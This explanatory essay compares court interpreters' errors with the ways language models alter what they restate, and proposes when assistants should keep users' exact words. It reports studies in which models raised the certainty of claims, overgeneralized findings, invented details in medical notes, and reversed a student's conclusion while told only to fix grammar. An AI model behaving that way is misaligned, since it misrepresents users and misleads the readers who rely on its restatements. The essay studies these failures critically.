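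In *Taylor v. State of Maryland* (2016), the prosecutor told the jury that Taylor had finally acknowledged what he did. Taylor's lawyer reminded jurors that they had never heard from the interpreter, but the trial judge told them to disregard the remark. Judge Arthur reversed the convictions because Taylor had had no chance to cross-examine the interpreter. The court didn't have to decide whether the interpreter had left out the word "if".

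The Eleventh Circuit has since limited *Charles*. In a 2022 case, it allowed translated transcripts of recorded phone calls without testimony from the original translator, because the defense had cross-examined witnesses who vouched for the transcripts. One of those witnesses had taken part in the calls. In *Charles*, nobody could have vouched for the interpreter in the same way, because the officer at Miami airport didn't speak Creole.

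A van-hire company that treats an assistant's note as the customer's own words is also applying a conduit rule, usually without considering any of the four factors.

### Why many appeals fail

Barkett agreed with Charles about the interpreter but upheld her conviction. Charles's lawyer hadn't raised the Confrontation Clause at trial, so the court could reverse only if the error was "plain", meaning that existing law already made it clear. It wasn't plain, because no binding decision had settled who the speaker was. Taylor's lawyer objected at trial and cited *Charles*, so Taylor benefited from the ruling.

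Courts have good reasons to insist on prompt objections. A trial judge who hears about a problem immediately can have the question repeated, while an appeal court may have to order a new trial. The rule also discourages lawyers from holding back an objection to use on appeal if they lose. But it is hard on people who don't speak the language, since they may not know that anything has gone wrong. Negron and Tran both won without having objected, perhaps because the gaps in their interpretation were obvious.

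Other appeals fail because the error was harmless, meaning it didn't affect the result. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012), the defendant blamed apparent inconsistencies in his story on an officer's poor translation. The majority accepted the officer as a language conduit. Judge Berzon thought the officer's Spanish wasn't good enough, but agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence made the error harmless. In Negron's case, Kaufman refused to call the error harmless, given the importance of the investigator's testimony and the number of witnesses Negron couldn't understand.

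An error also matters less when the same information reached the court some other way. In a 1999 Australian case, which Allsop discusses in *SZRMQ*, the judge accepted that there had been misinterpretations but let the decision stand because it rested on independent evidence, including information about conditions in the applicant's country.

Some people can't identify an error. The immigrant in the Ninth Circuit's 2004 case, Mendoza, had reported trouble understanding "very few words". She couldn't point to a misunderstanding that might have changed the decision, so the court presumed that there was none. That presumption is reasonable when the applicant has a recording to search, but when only the English survives, it penalizes her for lacking evidence that nobody kept.

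### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to correct the error during the hearing. Interpreters have a duty to correct their own mistakes, and follow-up questions can also expose mistakes. Several of the errors in *SZRMQ* caused confusion that the reviewer cleared up by asking again.

A judge can also have a second interpreter check the first one's work. In a Canadian trial, a juror sent the judge a note complaining that the interpreter was poor and asking for another. The defense wanted a mistrial. Law Times' *Interpreter fully captured meaning of words conveyed to and by accused* reports that the judge thought this premature and had another interpreter audit the testimony. The audit found imperfections, many of them about immaterial matters, and the judge refused a mistrial. The audit gave the judge better evidence than the juror's impression, but it happened only because the juror complained.

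Replacing the interpreter may not be enough if the earlier answers stay on the record. Jones describes a 1930 case in which a Mexican woman named Gonzales complained that she couldn't understand her interpreter. Officials tried two others, and she then denied most of the damaging answers the first interpreter had attributed to her. They still ordered her deported based on the whole record, and the appeal court held that she hadn't had a fair hearing.

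A second interpreter can check past testimony only if the original was recorded. The tapes helped Amadou because they preserved the Fulani, and the police video of Taylor showed his signing as well as the interpreter's English. A judge must also allow the check. Taylor's lawyer asked for a court interpreter to interpret the signing again for the jury, but the trial judge refused, so the jurors heard only the disputed version.

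The last resort is a new trial or hearing. According to Norton Tooby, an appeal court reversed in a 1974 Illinois case, *State v. Starling*, after both the prosecution and the defense complained about an interpreter's numerous errors. Getting a new trial or hearing can take years, and by then witnesses may have forgotten what they saw. Negron's appeal succeeded more than three years after his sentence, and Amadou waited over three years for the order granting him another hearing.

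### Serious errors in court and in the experiments

Courts are most likely to step in when someone missed much of a hearing or the interpreter was plainly incompetent. They also take errors about an important disputed fact seriously. They give less attention to changes in how a speaker comes across, although the juror experiments suggest that such changes can affect whether people believe a witness.

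In *SZRMQ*, the applicant said that a relative was "a bit unwell", but the interpreter replaced the hedge with an intensifier and said she was "totally sick". The applicant argued that the reviewer seemed to doubt how sick she had been, and that this had damaged his credibility. Robertson considered the error minor because the reviewer's finding depended on when two women had served in an armed group, not on how ill one of them was.

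In the other exchange, the applicant said "I made a wrong statement", and the interpreter said he had been "given a wrong information". The applicant had admitted a mistake, but the interpretation made him seem to blame someone else. Robertson found that later questions had apparently cleared this up and that nothing of substance depended on it. But the reviewer's reasons still referred to the applicant having been given wrong information, so the misunderstanding may have persisted.

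Robertson may well have been right about the reviewer's findings. But if the errors did harm, they probably harmed the reviewer's general impression of the applicant, which is hard to trace in written reasons. Amadou's immigration judge was unusually explicit, listing his "brief and dispassionate" account among her reasons for disbelieving him.

The courts and the experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Researchers can compare verdicts on two versions of the same testimony, but an appeal court has only one hearing to review and can't rerun it with the hedges restored. The court can accept that style affects listeners in general and still be unable to tell whether it affected the decision under appeal.

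Appeals are also a poor way to find cases where an interpreter made a witness more convincing. The witness has no reason to complain. A defendant might object if the witness testified for the prosecution, but would have to know that the original answer was less certain than the English.

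## How language models change what they restate

Language models are the systems behind AI assistants. Researchers can check their restatements more easily than an appeal court can check an interpreter's work. They have both the source and the restatement, and they can give the same sentence to several models or repeat a test with different instructions. This lets them measure how often each kind of change occurs.

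Most of the models researchers have tested raise the certainty of a claim more often than they lower it. Models also tend to make people's writing more formal and less personal. But the most careful measurements come from scientific and medical text, and there is less evidence about the messages people type to an assistant.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion, a change in how sure a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The change between a source and its rewrite is

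$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less sure. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero, so it measures how often certainty changes but not by how much.

No one can measure c(x) directly, so the researchers estimated only the direction and rough size of δ. They showed GPT-5.4 mini the two texts without revealing which was the original, and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently. The model chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers asked twice, swapping the order of the texts, because models can favor a text for its position. If the two answers favored different texts, they counted the result as a tie.

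As a check on this model judge, 129 people rated pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the judge reflects general opinion better than one person would.

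The judge may also find changes that aren't there. An early version reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had designed to be equally certain. It correctly identified 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. Noise could therefore account for most of a distortion rate of around 10%, but not most of a 50% rate.

### Scientific and medical sentences

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of the New York Times and the radiology sentences in simpler language. The table gives the certainty distortion rates.

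| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts were slight. The rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6% if they include only the pairs that the judge called clearly different. But a slight shift can still matter to a patient. One report described a heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The simplified version was "The heart is a normal size."

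Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But on scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and on radiology text, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

This shift toward certainty could arise simply because uncertain sentences have more room to become certain, so the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the uncertain sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the certain ones.

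The researchers suggest that distortion was lower in radiology because models have been trained on many scientific claims but have no prior information about a particular patient. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. For scientific paraphrases, models were told to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they couldn't just keep a "may". The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such rule, and the one for simplification included an instruction to preserve all clinical information.

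Models also tended to increase certainty when they rewrote whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In 800 radiology reports, they changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of claims. These figures are less reliable because the researchers had not checked the version of their judge used for documents against human ratings.

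### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate its source by applying a finding too widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this problem. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without specifying how many members it covered, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

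One trial tested two weekly doses of dulaglutide on young people with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks and found that they controlled blood sugar better than a placebo. Llama 3.3 summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the 26-week duration. An assistant would make the same kind of error if it turned the van driver's complaint into "Your vans have soft brakes."

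DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries of the same articles from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles, so a text can be shortened without overgeneralizing.

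### Repetition, model size and instructions

Text often passes through a model more than once. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The wording of one sentence about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "There could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present".

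Larger models still distorted many findings. In news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. The full-size GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1% of findings, slightly more than its nano version. It made only 15.1% of the findings more certain, so it must have made about 31% of them less certain. An assistant built on that model might well make its users sound too hesitant.

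Researchers disagree about the effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty. The two teams tested different models and measured different changes, so they could both be right, but developers can't assume that the least random setting is the most faithful.

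Instructions reduce distortion somewhat. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the basic prompt, telling models to preserve the meaning, not to make things up and to preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged across the five models, the distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equally common, while the imbalance remained under the other two instructions. But the changes balance only on average, and the model still misrepresents individual users when it drops one person's "maybe" and makes another sound less sure.

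A vaguer request for accuracy can make restatements less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one. The instruction didn't mention the scope of claims, and a developer who wants to preserve a particular feature should probably name it.

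### People's own writing

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. The other 45 worked alone.

Of the 55 people who could use the assistant, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it generate much of their text. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group that worked alone. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

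This comparison is weaker than it looks because people chose how much to use the model. Those without strong opinions about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Much of the text was also new, so its neutrality doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to restate what someone thought.

The other experiment, on editing, is closer to what the van driver wants for his letter. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

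They used software that represents each text as a point, with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits or fix only the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. In general revisions, they added both positive and negative emotional words, while the students hardly changed either.

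One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku made three changes that did not fix any grammatical mistake. It removed "perhaps", reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

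Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but give examples rather than a count. The distance between two points can't show whether an edit changed the argument or only the tone. The expert feedback may also have asked for changes to content, which would have conflicted with an instruction to fix only grammar. But the feedback can't explain all the changes, because the emotional shifts were even larger when the models worked without feedback.

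*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), which uses language learners' texts, notes that language models routinely mix necessary corrections with changes that only make the writing more fluent. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), one cause may be prompts that state a goal without specifying which edits are allowed.

Newer models differ in how much they change when they edit computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested whether models could repair a faulty program without rewriting the rest of it. GPT-5.5 fixed about 82% of the programs, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. These results don't show whether the same models differ as much when they edit a letter.

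### Consultations turned into notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of other model runs tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

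| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The patient recalls a blood sugar result of about 7.7% | 7.0% |
| A heart tracing still has to be arranged | It took place in the clinic that day |
| The doctor offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions |
| The pain "started yesterday" | It started on a specific calendar date |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin |
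| The patient reports inflamed knees | The patient denies swelling and redness |

Most of these examples replace something approximate, undecided or unknown with something definite, though not every error did. In one consultation, the doctor said sudden weight gain would be a reason for urgent contact, but the note put it with the instructions for a routine booking.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. Under different review standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes had at least one. One clinician upheld 20 of the 21 errors they checked and another upheld all 12 of theirs, which suggests that the errors were real. But the clinicians also judged as genuine all 13 candidate errors that the strict panel had rejected and that were mixed in with the others, so the panel probably missed many more.

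Doctors' corrections are another kind of evidence. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI scribes' drafts with doctors' final versions in 62,811 sections of notes. In the passages they reworded, doctors added hedges where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed all hedges in 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

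The drafts may therefore have sounded more certain than the doctors wanted, but not necessarily more certain than the conversations, which Zhou and colleagues did not examine. Doctors also hedge to protect themselves legally, so some of the doubt they added may not have come from the conversations.

Summaries can drop a speaker's casual hedges but still express some doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. The summaries had a lower rate of hedges overall, with fewer conversational hedges but more formal ones. The English equivalent would be fewer uses of "kinda" and more of "possibly".

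### Memories and summaries of long chats

An assistant's stored notes about a user can stay close to the user's words and still mislead. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT memories, an average of 84% of entries shared wording with something the user had written. Most entries were well grounded, though some went slightly beyond what the user had meant. But shared wording is little evidence that a note preserves the user's level of certainty. A note like "Brakes soft since Tuesday" can consist entirely of the van driver's own words and still misstate how sure the driver was.

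*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory systems can turn hearsay into a confident statement of fact. Keeping a word such as "reportedly" does not reliably prevent this, because one model may treat the claim as doubtful and another as true. The proposed fix is to tell the model that writes the memory to phrase uncertain claims tentatively, so that the memory preserves how sure the user was.

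When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, the system may replace the earlier part with a summary that restates it, a step known as compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked 269 requirements that were still in force at compaction, and the summaries contradicted only three. This suggests that summaries rarely reverse requirements, but they can also leave them out. The test accepted any wording from which a reader could recover the requirement, so it would not have detected a change of tone.

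Some of the rewording is deliberate. The compaction prompt in *SuffiCE* (2026) tells the model to restate the task as it understands it instead of copying the wording, but to copy important identifiers and values exactly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces a prompt from an AI agent called OpenClaw that forbids the model to attribute one person's statements to another. The prompt also has the model condense its previous summary together with the new messages. A remark from early in a chat may therefore be rewritten several times, as the radiology sentences were, and could become more certain each time.

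### Why models do it

Compression partly explains why language models restate claims as more certain than they were. Hedges take up space, so a model that shortens a text may drop them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

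Genre conventions probably contribute too. Science journalists often write that researchers "have discovered" something, and Claude Haiku and Gemini used similar phrases in their news versions. But models seem to go further than journalists. Human-written news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, about half the rate of the most faithful model. The comparison is rough, since journalists had information and aims that the models didn't. Genre also doesn't easily explain why models distort findings in plain paraphrases.

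In Fox and colleagues' tests, two of the three AI scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have happened. This may be partly because clinical notes normally have a section for examination findings, and a model that has learned what a complete note looks like may fill that section in.

Companies also train models to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters favor confident, polished answers, models will learn to write that way. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and others in which a preference for expressions of certainty emerged after this training, though that study examined answers to questions, not rewrites. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the same training could explain why models make essays both more emotional and more analytical, since both changes might persuade more readers.

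This explanation covers the widest range of changes, but the evidence for it is indirect. A better test would compare a model's rewrites before and after preference training. GPT-5.4 also tends to lower certainty when it rewrites news, which shows that commercially trained models don't always raise certainty.

Models might also strengthen claims they would endorse anyway. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models about each scientific claim, and found no meaningful link between the models' answers and the changes they made. This explanation may work better for overgeneralization. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated broad scientific statements higher than either laypeople or scientists did. A model that rates a broad claim highly may be less likely to keep a narrower one.

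### How the changes compare with interpreters'

Interpreters and models both alter style, but models lean more consistently in one direction.

| Feature | Court interpreters | Language models | Text the models restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty and hedges | Some add hedges and others drop them | Most raise certainty more often than they lower it | Scientific findings and radiology reports |
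| Formality | Higher in English, lower in Spanish | Higher | Students' essays and spoken videos |
| First person | Kept, as a rule of the profession | Fewer pronouns, and less personal writing | Students' essays |
| Scope of a claim | Not a focus of the courtroom studies | Often broader | Scientific papers |

The source material listed in the last column limits how far these results apply to a van-hire company. The essays, chat requirements and ChatGPT memories are users' own words, and the consultations are at least ordinary speech. But the precise figures on certainty come from the writing of scientists and radiologists, who hedge carefully. A model might preserve the hedges in "kinda soft, maybe since Tuesday" more or less reliably than "may suggest". The student's lost "perhaps" shows that a model can also drop an ordinary writer's hedge, but not how often this happens.

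The causes also differ, because court interpreters work from memory and under time pressure, while a model has the whole source available as it writes. In that respect, models are more like the translators in Hale's experiment, who tidied testimony even when they had it in writing.

An interpreter's habits affect the witnesses that interpreter works with, and a colleague may have the opposite habits. A company that uses one model to restate what every customer says applies the same tendencies to all of them. If the model usually removes doubt, the company's files will show too many customers as confident, and reading more files won't reveal the error.

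## Deciding when an assistant should follow the interpreter's standard

Whether an assistant should follow the court interpreter's standard depends on who will read the restatement, whether the user can check it, what is at stake and whether the user asked for improvement. The standard would rule out most of the changes that language models make, including the ones a user wants when asking for an email to be tidied. But an assistant that never followed it could turn a customer's suspicion into an accusation.

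Courts and police forces have long restated what people say within one language, and their records show many of the same problems as interpreted testimony. A rule made for foreign-language testimony may therefore also be relevant when everyone speaks English.

### Restatement within one language

American court reporters must transcribe speech with at least 95% accuracy to be certified. In *Testifying While Black*, the linguist Taylor Jones and colleagues (2019) played 27 Philadelphia court reporters recordings of everyday sentences in African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. On average, the reporters got about 83% of the words right but only about 60% of the sentences. One reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood", which means that he isn't usually there, as "We going to be in this neighborhood".

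The researchers also asked the reporters to paraphrase what they had heard, and only about a third of the paraphrases were accurate. The sentences came without a surrounding conversation, which made the test harder than a trial in one way. An assistant that receives typed messages can misunderstand them but not mishear them, so the paraphrases are the more relevant result. The paraphrases don't show how well language models understand African American English.

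A transcript can also mislead when every word is right. Warren Demesme, a suspect in Louisiana, told detectives that if they thought he did it, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". In 2017 the state's Supreme Court declined to hear his case, and Justice Scott Crichton wrote that an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" was not a request for a lawyer. With a comma before "dog", or the spelling "dawg", a reader would see that Demesme was addressing the detective. Crichton may have put more weight on the "if" at the start of the sentence, but the transcript made the request look more ambiguous.

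Police officers often go further and write the statement themselves, turning a witness's interview answers into a first-person account for the witness to sign. The account usually omits the questions, so the witness seems to have volunteered everything. Michael Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared investigators' supposedly verbatim notes of 20 interviews with children against the recordings. The notes left out 57% of what the interviewers said and 25% of the relevant details the children gave. The investigators also tended to record details as answers to more open-ended questions than the ones they had asked, which made the children's accounts look more spontaneous.

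Police officers can also attribute their own phrasing to a suspect. Derek Bentley was hanged in England in 1953 for the murder of a policeman whom his companion had shot. Officers swore that Bentley had dictated his statement without being questioned. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard later noticed that it used "I then" rather than "then I" about once every 190 words. The phrase appeared once in 165,000 words in a large sample of ordinary speech, but once in 119 words in statements by police officers. Bentley's 582-word statement contained only three examples, but they are hard to reconcile with the officers' account. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1998, mainly because the trial judge had summed up unfairly.

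An assistant's edited letter has the same form as these statements, and its reader can't tell which words came from whom.

### A procedure

A company designing an assistant can answer most of the questions below in advance because it knows where the summaries will go. The assistant has to answer the rest as it works.

1. Did the user ask for a change? If so, the assistant may change the feature that the user named, and nothing else. "Make this more formal" covers register but not certainty.
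2. Who will read the restatement? If only the user will, the assistant can choose its own words, provided that the facts and doubts stay the same. If another person or a program will read it, or if the assistant can't tell, it should assume that the reader won't see the source.
3. Can the user check it before anyone relies on it? The user needs to see both texts in time and have a fair chance of spotting a missing "maybe". If not, the assistant should keep every hedge, every limit on a claim and every indication of who said what.
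4. What could go wrong? If blame, money, health, liberty or someone's honesty may depend on the wording, the assistant should quote the user or attach the source.

Only a request from the user loosens the standard. The other questions determine how strictly an assistant should apply it to whatever the user didn't ask to change.

Potential harm includes harm to other people. A mechanic could lose a job over a firmer complaint about a van, just as a more fluent prosecution witness hurt the defendant in the mock-jury experiment.

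Strict fidelity is much easier for an assistant than for an interpreter, because an assistant can paste the user's sentence into a note. An interpreter has to translate a Spanish-speaking witness's words for a jury that speaks English. An assistant's designers should therefore have a good reason for letting it paraphrase anything that somebody may later dispute.

| Restatement | Usual reader | Can the user check it in time? | What the procedure requires |
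|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The user | Yes, if it is short | Any wording, with the same facts and doubts |
| Edit | Someone the user is writing to | Yes, with some effort | Changes only to what the user asked to change |
| Summary for a third party | Staff who weren't in the chat | Rarely | Doubts and limits kept, disputed points quoted |
| Stored memory | The assistant, in a later chat | Sometimes | Doubts kept, guesses marked as guesses |
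| Hand-off | The person or program doing the job | Rarely | The user's own words wherever possible |

### The letter and the spirit of a request

The companies that make assistants have published their own answers to some of these questions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a frequently revised public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 29, 2026 revision, which reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

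In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, which is a different aim from faithfulness to words. The models were to allow for the possibility that a user had made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not", and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. A court interpreter would translate the sentence as spoken, without the "not", and leave any correction to the lawyers. Neither approach allows the assistant or interpreter to correct the mistake silently.

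The October 2026 version deals with intentions that the user hasn't formed yet. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this with the user, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Suppose the van driver's letter calls the hire company a bunch of crooks. Under this rule, the assistant may ask whether he wants to send that, but it may not quietly change "crooks" to "disappointing". Australian interpreters have much the same rule, which forbids them to soften a message.

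OpenAI was more specific about editing in the October 2025 version. When a user asked a model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model was to change only what the user had asked it to change. In a chat, it could point out that other changes were needed. In one example, a short program was meant to find the smallest number in a list, but a mistake made it return zero whenever every number was positive. The user asked only for labels showing what type of data each part handled. The model was supposed to add the labels, leave the mistake in and mention it.

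If a developer wanted only the finished text, the model was supposed to leave the mistake in and not mention it. This seems reasonable for code, which the developer will presumably test. It works less well for a customer's message to a stranger, because nobody who could explain an odd date will be told about it.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) rely less on rules in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. They want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. They also want Claude to point out other bugs when it fixes one in a user's code, but not necessarily to fix them.

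In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. But they think clear rules make the most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be reliable. Both conditions often hold when an assistant writes a note that the user will never see, because a mistake may be serious and models measurably tend to make people sound too sure. Their reasoning therefore supports a fixed rule for such notes, even if Claude relies on judgment when editing a birthday speech.

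These documents describe how models are intended to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests to measure how well they do. The Claude Haiku model that reversed a student's argument when asked to correct the grammar interpreted its instructions too liberally.

### The procedure applied

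**Read-backs.** The van driver can easily check a read-back, so "Shall I report soft brakes and swap the van?" is fine if all he wants is another van. If the same sentence then goes into an incident file, he should see exactly what the file's reader will see. OpenAI's 2025 version similarly required the model to tell the user what information it would send, and to whom, for sensitive or irreversible actions.

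One of OpenAI's examples shows how a read-back can go wrong. A user asks for a business trip to London and gives dates, a departure airport and an area for the hotel. The model's read-back covers all of these, then adds a preference for non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It marks the non-stop flights as an assumption, but the budget and deadline appear in the same list as the user's instructions, although the user mentioned neither. Proposing a spending limit is sensible, and the user can still object, but a hurried user might think they had already agreed to the figure.

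Too many read-backs also defeat their purpose. OpenAI warned in 2025 that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a good example of deciding when to ask by considering what could go wrong. In the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed.

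**Summaries for a third party.** The driver can't check the summary, and whoever writes it may not know what will depend on it. A routine report can become evidence after an accident. His message is 15 words long, shorter than most careful summaries of it would be, so the assistant should copy it. After a long chat about dates and deposits, the assistant could summarize the arrangements and quote what he said about the brakes.

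When a user asks an assistant to make his letter more formal, the assistant still has to keep his doubts. If he asks for a stronger letter, he could mean a firmer demand or more certain claims. The assistant can make his demand for a refund firmer without new information, but it should ask him before making "maybe since Tuesday" more certain, because only he knows whether he noticed the problem with the brakes on Tuesday.

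When an assistant stores a memory about a user, the reader is the assistant itself, weeks later, and the user may never look at it. As KIberblick describes the October 2026 Spec, models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred, and they should not turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the driver once asks for a formal letter to a hire company, the assistant shouldn't make his messages to his sister formal too. The assistant should also label "user is anxious about driving" as an inference, or it may later treat it as something he said.

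Under OpenAI's 2025 version, when a model handed work to other agents, they had to stay within the limits the user had agreed to. That restricts what the other agents can do, but it doesn't guarantee they get an accurate account of what the user wants. An agent could stay within a repair budget and still fix the wrong thing because the model wrote "worn" instead of "soft" in the hand-off note.

In hand-offs, the assistant sometimes ought to leave things out for privacy. In an example that KIberblick takes from the October 2026 Spec, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Leaving it out doesn't break an interpreter's ban on omissions, because the ban covers only what the speaker says to the other party, and she wasn't telling her colleagues about the pregnancy. The assistant must still keep any "maybe" in what she does want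 to tell them.

### When the user wants a summary

Courts object to summary interpreting because the interpreter decides what is important, and an assistant that summarizes a chat does the same. A strict critic could add that models' summaries often overstate things, and that users who ask for a summary may not realize this.

Rogelio Negron got only summaries of the English testimony at his trial, although he had a right to all of it and no way to get the rest. The rule against summaries protects people who, like him, have no choice. A user who asks an assistant to summarize their own chat has chosen the shorter version and can scroll up to read the full one, so it would be odd to apply the rule there.

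This answer works only when people ask the assistant to condense their own words. When a hire company asks for summaries of its customers' chats, the customers haven't chosen anything, so the courts' objection still applies to them. The company can still use summaries, but it should keep the chats and let staff open the original from the summary. It can also require that a summary claim no more than its source, a standard the medical experts' summaries generally met.

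### When the assistant is one of the parties

An interpreter works between two people without taking sides, but an assistant is a party to the conversation because it answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks. People expect an assistant to take part in this way, however the dispute over the conduit model is resolved.

An assistant also has to show that it has understood, and repeating the user's words is a poor way to do that. If it replies to the driver with "You think the brakes were kinda soft", he learns only that it can copy. If it asks "So the pedal goes down further than usual?", he can correct it and explain that the van just takes longer to stop. A read-back in different words tests understanding in a way that a perfectly faithful one can't. This is the best argument against applying the interpreter's standard to every restatement, and it is why the procedure leaves the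 wording of read-backs open.

But the assistant should not add the new wording to the record until the user has confirmed it. New Jersey's interpreters keep their own remarks separate from the speaker's, and an assistant can do the same. OpenAI's 2025 version included an example of a user who wanted help with an angry resignation letter. In the model answer, the assistant first reminded the user that they were saving for a house. An interpreter could never do that, but it is acceptable for an assistant because the user can see who is giving the advice. If the assistant had softened the letter out of the same concern, the user might not have known it was giving advice at all.

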